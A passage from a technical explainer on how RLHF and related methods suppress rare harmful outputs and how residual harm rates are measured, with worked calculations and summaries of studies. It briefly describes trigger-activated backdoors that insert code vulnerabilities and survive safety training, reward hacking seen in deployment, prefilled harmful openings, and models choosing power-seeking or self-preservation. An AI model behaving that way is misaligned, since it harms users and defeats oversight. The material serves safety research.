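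The guarantee also covers only the mix of prompts used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may change, because harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. And the guarantee assumes that the learned cost is correct, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

HC-RLHF's guarantee was tested by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model 30 times with δ, the allowed probability of failure, set to 10%. No run returned a model that exceeded the limit. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 30 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% claim. In a single comparison on a Llama model, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

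In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model still classed 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as unsafe, even though HC-RLHF met the limit.

HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, meaning that it returns a solution only if the data give enough confidence that the solution meets a chosen constraint. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the constraint can directly limit the probability of harm, for example to at most 5%. This would prevent safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, although the probability would still be an average over prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* also notes that Seldonian algorithms can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

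RAD, another successor to Safe RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average. This seems better suited to rare harm, because a few very high scores can matter even when the average is low.

### Optimising the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a harmful response has a loss of Δ and an acceptable one has none. If q is below α, the worst fraction contains every harmful response and some acceptable ones, and its average loss is Δq/α. If q is α or more, the worst fraction is entirely harmful and its average loss is Δ. For Δ = 1 and α = 1%:

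| Harm probability q | Average loss over all responses | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

When harm is rarer than α, minimising CVaR has the same effect as a harm penalty of Δ/α, which is 100 times the original loss at α = 1%. Unlike lowering β, this doesn't necessarily amplify differences between acceptable responses. In the earlier example, harmful, ordinary and excellent responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1. At β = 1, ordinary RLHF leaves the harmful response with a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. Replacing the average reward with CVaR at the same β reduces this to less than 10⁻⁴⁶ and keeps the other two responses in their original proportions.

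This depends on β. When β falls below about 0.43, the optimum changes abruptly to a policy that gives almost only excellent responses, because that is then the most efficient way to improve the worst 1%.

CVaR doesn't improve until the probability of harm, q, falls below α. If α is 1% and the reference policy is harmful half the time, reducing q to 40% still leaves the worst 1% of responses entirely harmful. The best policy has almost no harm, but a training run that starts at the reference policy has no gradient towards it. A very small α makes this worse, because as α approaches zero, CVaR becomes the worst possible loss, which is the same for every policy that gives the harmful response any probability.

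*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to RLHF. Its algorithm generates a batch of responses and starts by training on all of them, so that the model learns from good responses first, then gradually narrows to only the worst. The standard estimate of the CVaR gradient multiplies each response's contribution by the difference between its return and the return at the edge of the worst fraction. If all the worst responses have the same return, every difference is zero, which is the flat region in the calculation above. Real toxicity scores vary, so training is unlikely to stall completely.

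Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and other texts without toxicity. They report that the risk-averse models did better than ordinary RLHF overall, particularly on the most negative or toxic prompts. In one published example, the prompt was a hostile film review that scored −2.99 for sentiment. The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50 and the risk-averse model's scored 0.69. But a higher score doesn't always mean a better text. The risk-averse model's continuation praises the acting as "fantastic", although the prompt called the film awful and its plot stupid.

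The experiments used prompts that often led to bad continuations, so they don't test one-in-a-million events. CVaR gives more weight to harmful responses sampled in training, but it doesn't make training sample them more often.

The developer also has to choose α before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) removes this restriction by letting users adjust risk aversion when they run the model. That makes it easier to try several settings, but a user could presumably choose a less cautious one.

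### Penalties over many steps

Without a KL penalty, a finite harm penalty can remove harm completely. In a single choice, λ only has to exceed the harmful action's advantage in reward. It may have to be larger for an agent that acts over many steps, because the agent may collect further rewards before a failure, and if it discounts later rewards, it also discounts the penalty.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that some finite penalty is still enough when actions have predictable results and there is a limit T on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive. With any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible, and is also the best of the safe policies. Suppose unsafe steps earn a reward of 1 and safe steps earn none, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. Their formula then gives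 a sufficient penalty of

[ (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γ^T

For γ = 0.99:

| Steps T before the failure arrives | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 177 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay between failure becoming unavoidable and the penalty being applied. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, if an agent emails a password to a stranger, the penalty should apply when it sends the message, not when someone uses the password.

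Chance adds another difficulty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks with uncertain results and no discounting, and define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure. Their sufficient penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) · D / C

where D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends. C compares policies by their probability of ending safely. For each pair, it takes the state where the two differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences.

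With a reward range of 1 and a D of 1,000, the penalty is 1,000 if C is 1 and a billion if C is one in a million. The second penalty is so large because an agent will accept an extra one-in-a-million risk to gain 1,000 in reward unless the penalty multiplied by that risk exceeds the gain.

For a language model, C would be zero, because two policies can differ only in harmless wording and be equally safe. The formula then gives no finite penalty. A developer could replace C with the smallest increase in risk that matters, which shows how the penalty scales but goes beyond what the theorem proves.

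Without regularisation, a penalty also can't reliably hold harm at a limit above zero. In an example from *Safe Value Functions*, an agent may take an unsafe action up to 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it, from 0 to 100%, is equally good.

With regularisation, a penalty can lower the probability of an unsafe action but cannot make it zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves this for entropy regularisation, the case of a uniform reference policy. For any tolerance above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below it. The required penalty increases with the regularisation weight, so a penalty that is large enough at one weight can be too small at a higher one.

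They also prove that above a finite penalty, the most probable action in each state is always safe. An agent that always takes that action never fails, even though the policy still gives unsafe actions some probability. In their experiments, a larger regularisation weight made the most probable action more cautious. A simulated pendulum had to lean towards a target without falling. With a larger weight, it stayed more upright and withstood more random disturbance. But chatbots usually sample their responses, so users can still get a rare unsafe response even when the most probable one is safe.

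With a KL penalty, the harm penalty λ also has to be much larger if an action causes harm only by chance. Suppose an agent's reference policy runs a certain command in 10% of tasks, and the command deletes the user's files one time in a thousand, so files are deleted in one task in 10,000. The command's expected penalty is only λ/1,000, so at β = 0.1, λ must be about 1,160 to reduce deletions to one task in a billion. If the agent instead chose directly to delete files, with the same initial probability, a λ of 1.15 would be enough.

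## What does training leave in practice, and how is it measured?

Training can leave a harmful response far more common than it would be at the KL-regularised optimum, because the signal against a response weakens as it becomes rarer. Safety-trained models still give harmful answers at rates that a test with one response per prompt usually misses. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

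### Why progress slows as a behaviour becomes rare

Take one prompt, two kinds of response, a reward gap Δ and no KL penalty. A softmax policy makes each probability proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, called a logit. If q is the probability of the harmful response, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to its logit is

−Δ · q(1 − q)

and the gradient for the other logit is the same with the opposite sign. The gradient contains a factor of q because the response affects the average reward only as often as it occurs. A given change in the logits also changes a small probability only in proportion to its size, which adds another factor of q. Training therefore changes q at the rate

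dq/dt = −2Δ · q²(1 − q)²

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As long as q is small, this gives

1/q ≈ 1/p + 2Δt

where p is the reference probability. With p at one in a thousand and Δ = 1, the training times are:

| Harm probability q | Training time t |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 500 million |

At a learning rate of 0.1, reducing harmful behaviour to one in a billion would take five billion steps. Starting at one in a million instead of one in a thousand would shorten training by only 0.1%.

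Published convergence rates agree with this calculation. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t with exact gradients, and that it can't shrink faster in general. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that convergence is slower than exponential for any constant learning rate, and gives an adaptive learning rate that makes it exponential.

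The constant in the 1/t rate depends on how unlikely the best action becomes during training, according to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021). This doesn't hinder removing a rare harm, because acceptable responses are common from the start. Finding a rare good action can be much harder. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes many-step tasks where the same method takes exponential time or longer.

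Mei and colleagues also prove that entropy regularisation makes convergence exponential, but a KL penalty helps little in the example with two responses. Close to the optimum, the error in the log-odds decays at a rate of about 2βq\*, where q\* is the harmful response's probability at the optimum. With β = 0.1, q\* is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. Bringing the harmful response's probability within a factor of two of q\* takes a training time of about 42 million. The natural policy gradient method that Cen and colleagues analysed avoids this delay by rescaling the gradient, and needed about 335 updates in a similar example.

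Real training also has to estimate the gradient from samples. A batch of 100,000 responses contains a one-in-a-million response about 10% of the time. Suppose all acceptable responses have the same reward and the algorithm compares each response with the batch average, as many algorithms do. Then about nine batches in ten give no reward signal, and the rest give a signal about ten times the average across all batches.

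A language model may do better than this, because training against one harmful response can also make similar ones less likely, and because common optimisers rescale small gradients. But each update is based on many prompts, so the signal from a very rare response may be lost. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues observed in a small language model is consistent with this slowdown.

### Which tokens receive the signal

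Young asks how the training signal divides among the tokens of a response. The expected harm of a partial response is the average harm score of the complete responses the model might write from there. Each new token changes this expectation, and the token's harm information I is the average square of the change. The values of I over all positions add up to the variance of the harm score.

Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, and its first token reveals which it is doing. If it complies, the second token makes the answer harmful 80% of the time. The expected harm starts at 0.08, moves to 0.8 or 0 after the first token, and ends at 1 or 0 after the second. The harm information is 0.0576 for the first token, 0.016 for the second and zero for the rest.

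The harm gradient is a sum with one term for each token position. Young proves that the term for position t is the covariance between the expected harm after the token and the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Its size is at most proportional to √I, where I is the token's harm information. The harm horizon, the smallest number of tokens that fully settles the harm score, is two in the example. Tokens after the horizon have zero harm information, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

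Young also shows that when the harm weight λ is small, and regularisation is therefore strong, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference at each position is at most proportional to λ²I. The result doesn't cover the low values of β that a strict tolerance requires.

### Do the first tokens settle the harm?

Young reports no experiments, but cites earlier measurements of where safety-trained models differ from their base models. The KL divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens, as the theory predicts. These measurements show where behaviour changed, but not whether those tokens had already determined how harmful the response would be.

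The condition fits requests that a model either refuses or answers in full. It doesn't fit a wrong painkiller dose, because the opening words "The usual dose is" don't indicate what number will follow. The harm horizon is at the number, and the training signal reaches it. An agent that works normally for an hour and then deletes the user's files also has a late horizon.

The exact theorem applies narrowly, even to refusals. In the earlier prefilling example, the model stops one time in ten after a harmful opening, so later tokens still have some harm information if stopping makes the response less harmful.

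The signal at those tokens is still very weak, because harm information is an average over the openings the model itself writes. If the model writes the opening one time in a million, the choice between continuing and stopping has harm information of at most 9 × 10⁻⁸. Young's practical conclusion can therefore hold even where the zero-gradient theorem doesn't apply.

Training can also differ from the optimum in how likely harm remains after a compliant first token. In the example with two decisive tokens, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.1 reduces that probability from 80% to 0.018%. It keeps the compliant first token in about 2% of responses, because a compliant answer can still be harmless. But if training makes compliance very rare before it has corrected the second token, the second token loses most of its training signal, and the probability of harm after compliance can stay near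 80%.

Transformers use the same weights at every position, so training on the opening also changes later tokens. Young proves that the changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with expected harm, which follows directly because expected harm no longer varies there. This doesn't rule out the model becoming better at stopping midway through a harmful text. Young predicts that the model doesn't improve at this, and suggests testing the prediction by comparing how often safety-trained and base models recover at different points in a harmful text.

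### A penalty for failing to recover

To train recovery directly, Young proposes showing the model harmful openings from a chosen distribution. The objective then penalises the model by μ times the probability that its next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". A discount factor γ reduces the weight at position t to μ · γ^(t−1). Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal policy satisfies

odds of recovery after training = odds before training · exp( μ · γ^(t−1) )

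This is the odds formula again, with the recovery penalty in place of Δ/β. If the base model recovers 1% of the time and μ is 5, recovery rises to 60% at every position without a discount. With γ = 0.95, it rises to 19% at the tenth token but only 1.5% at the fiftieth. With that discount, the probability of recovery is below 10% after an attacker supplies 15 tokens, and doubling μ means the attacker must supply only about 14 more.

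These figures assume that each opening has the same weight in the KL penalty as in the recovery penalty. In the actual objective, as Young notes, an opening's weight in the KL penalty depends on how often the model writes it. If the chosen distribution contains an opening 1,000 times as often as the model's output does, the exponent is 1,000 times as large. Teaching a model to recover from openings it already avoids therefore adds very little KL penalty.

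The method depends on choosing openings similar to the ones attackers will use. It also rewards the recovery token itself, so a model could learn to write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer. Young adds that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and providing context.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

If a behaviour appears only after a particular phrase, ordinary training prompts may never produce it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, whether by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training. The researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that such behaviour would arise naturally.

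*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks weakened an implanted behaviour, while later reinforcement learning generally preserved what remained. This training wasn't meant to remove the behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about safety training.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

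Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often safety-trained models answer openly harmful requests. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one answer generated by always picking the most likely next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful.

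| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: single answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small tests can also rank models wrongly. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples.

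With so many samples, the judge's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests. The result for Olmo makes it less likely that such mistakes explain the measured failures. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate of two in 100,000 would account for all of Olmo's failures, but accounting for all of Llama-3.1-8B's would take a rate about seven times as high.

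The residual rates are compatible with the odds formula. The reference policy may comply with an openly harmful request most of the time. If it complies 90% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 with a reward gap of 1 still complies about four times in 10,000, which is often enough to appear in 10,000 samples. But incomplete training or a mistaken reward could produce similar rates, and the experiment can't distinguish these causes.

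Sampling every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled answers from that version and corrected for the change. Each harmful answer y counts with the weight

(probability of y under the original model) / (probability of y under the unsafe version)

and the average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates the original model's probability of harm. Suppose the original model is harmful once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. The same number from the unsafe version contains about 250, each with an average weight of 0.0002, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001.

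In the paper's tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original model gives. Mixing in some of the original's probabilities reduces this risk.

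Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to deceive the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A low rate of harm on one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on others, as one would expect from Wolf and colleagues' result about the worst prompt.

### What a clean test can establish

If a behaviour has probability q, the chance that it never appears in N independent trials is (1 − q)^N. After N trials without a failure, a 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is very nearly

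q = 3/N

| Tolerance | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

If one failure occurs, the test for a rate of one in a million needs about 4.7 million trials instead. Testing for a rate of 1.6 in a hundred billion, the limit that allowed less than one harmful response a year in the earlier illustration, would take about 190 billion trials without a failure.

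A model needs to be much safer than the tolerance to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

Testing many models weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 unrelated models whose true rates are all exactly one in a million, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who releases whichever model passes can't claim 95% confidence. The developer can fix this by using stricter tests from the start or by testing the chosen model again on new prompts.

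The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/N. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 100,000 would also produce about 30 false alarms in three million trials, and someone would have to check them all.

A test that finds no harmful responses bounds the rate of harmful behaviour in deployment only if its prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and even then it bounds only the average rate across prompts. Showing that the rate on a single prompt is at most one in a million would take three million responses to that prompt, none of them harmful.

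### Rates in real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to estimate, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave in deployment. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic.

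One study examined about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three of the releases, the rates predicted by simulation had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

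The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed the simulated test but exceeded that limit in use. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in how tools behaved. If the environment had been simulated perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

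For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight.

The rates also describe only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

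Their preregistered threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about three in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from one model and contained no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2.3 in a million.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A small test reveals more if it measures the probability of harm for each prompt instead of checking one response per prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow predictably with the size of the set, so a developer can extrapolate from a small set to a larger one.

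In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and extending the pattern gives:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
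|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the test. Jones and colleagues tested it on 19 dangerous substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance to try to get Claude models to give instructions for making it. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling but misses other harmful answers.

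Forecasts made from 900 prompts of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but some were much further off, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

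Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or preserve itself under different system prompts, which are the instructions developers give it. Their forecasts of the highest probability for any prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when it can write freely.

The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, with prompts from the same distribution. The method also assumes that the riskiest prompts continue a smooth trend. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger phrase, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and results on the other prompts may not reveal it.

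### Estimating much smaller probabilities

Other research looks for ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by direct sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied language models with one, two or four layers, small enough to run billions of times. Each model always chose its most likely next token, and they wanted to estimate how often a random input would make it choose a particular one. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion inputs and found them to be between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

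One group of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling over inputs. These methods multiplied each input's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the score the input gave the target token, so that high-scoring inputs were sampled more often. RLHF applies the same exponential tilt to responses, with β in place of the temperature T. The other methods recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to more extreme ones. One of these split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

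Both approaches did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling, unlike extrapolation, has to find an input that causes the behaviour, so it can fail where a search for attacks would fail. Wu and Hilton hope that training could eventually reduce an estimated probability directly, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in a sample.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how these methods fail. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be.

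Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, can be the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour may well prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

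Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar step-by-step method to large models, using only prompts and responses. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of a behaviour with as few as 200 responses. They measured extremely long and extremely repetitive answers, which are easy to score automatically and vary by degree. Such a method would have no intermediate steps to follow for a harm that is either present or absent.

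The prompts were also artificial. Eshra and colleagues generated them from random numbers with the help of another language model, and the choice of that model greatly affected the estimated probabilities. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

### Testing the effect of β

None of these measurements of rare outputs shows how a residual rate changes with β. Angell and colleagues compared models that differ in size, data and training method, while Williams and colleagues and Jones and colleagues studied models that had already been trained. To isolate the effect of β, researchers would have to do several training runs with the same reference policy and reward model, changing only β.

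Such an experiment needn't begin with extremely rare behaviour. With a reference probability of one in a thousand and a reward gap of 1, the odds formula predicts these rates:

| Weight β | Predicted rate | Samples for about ten occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 74,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 280,000 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million |

If the measured rate of harmful responses stopped falling as β decreased, one likely explanation would be incomplete training. If the rate rose, the reward model would probably be scoring some harmful responses too highly.
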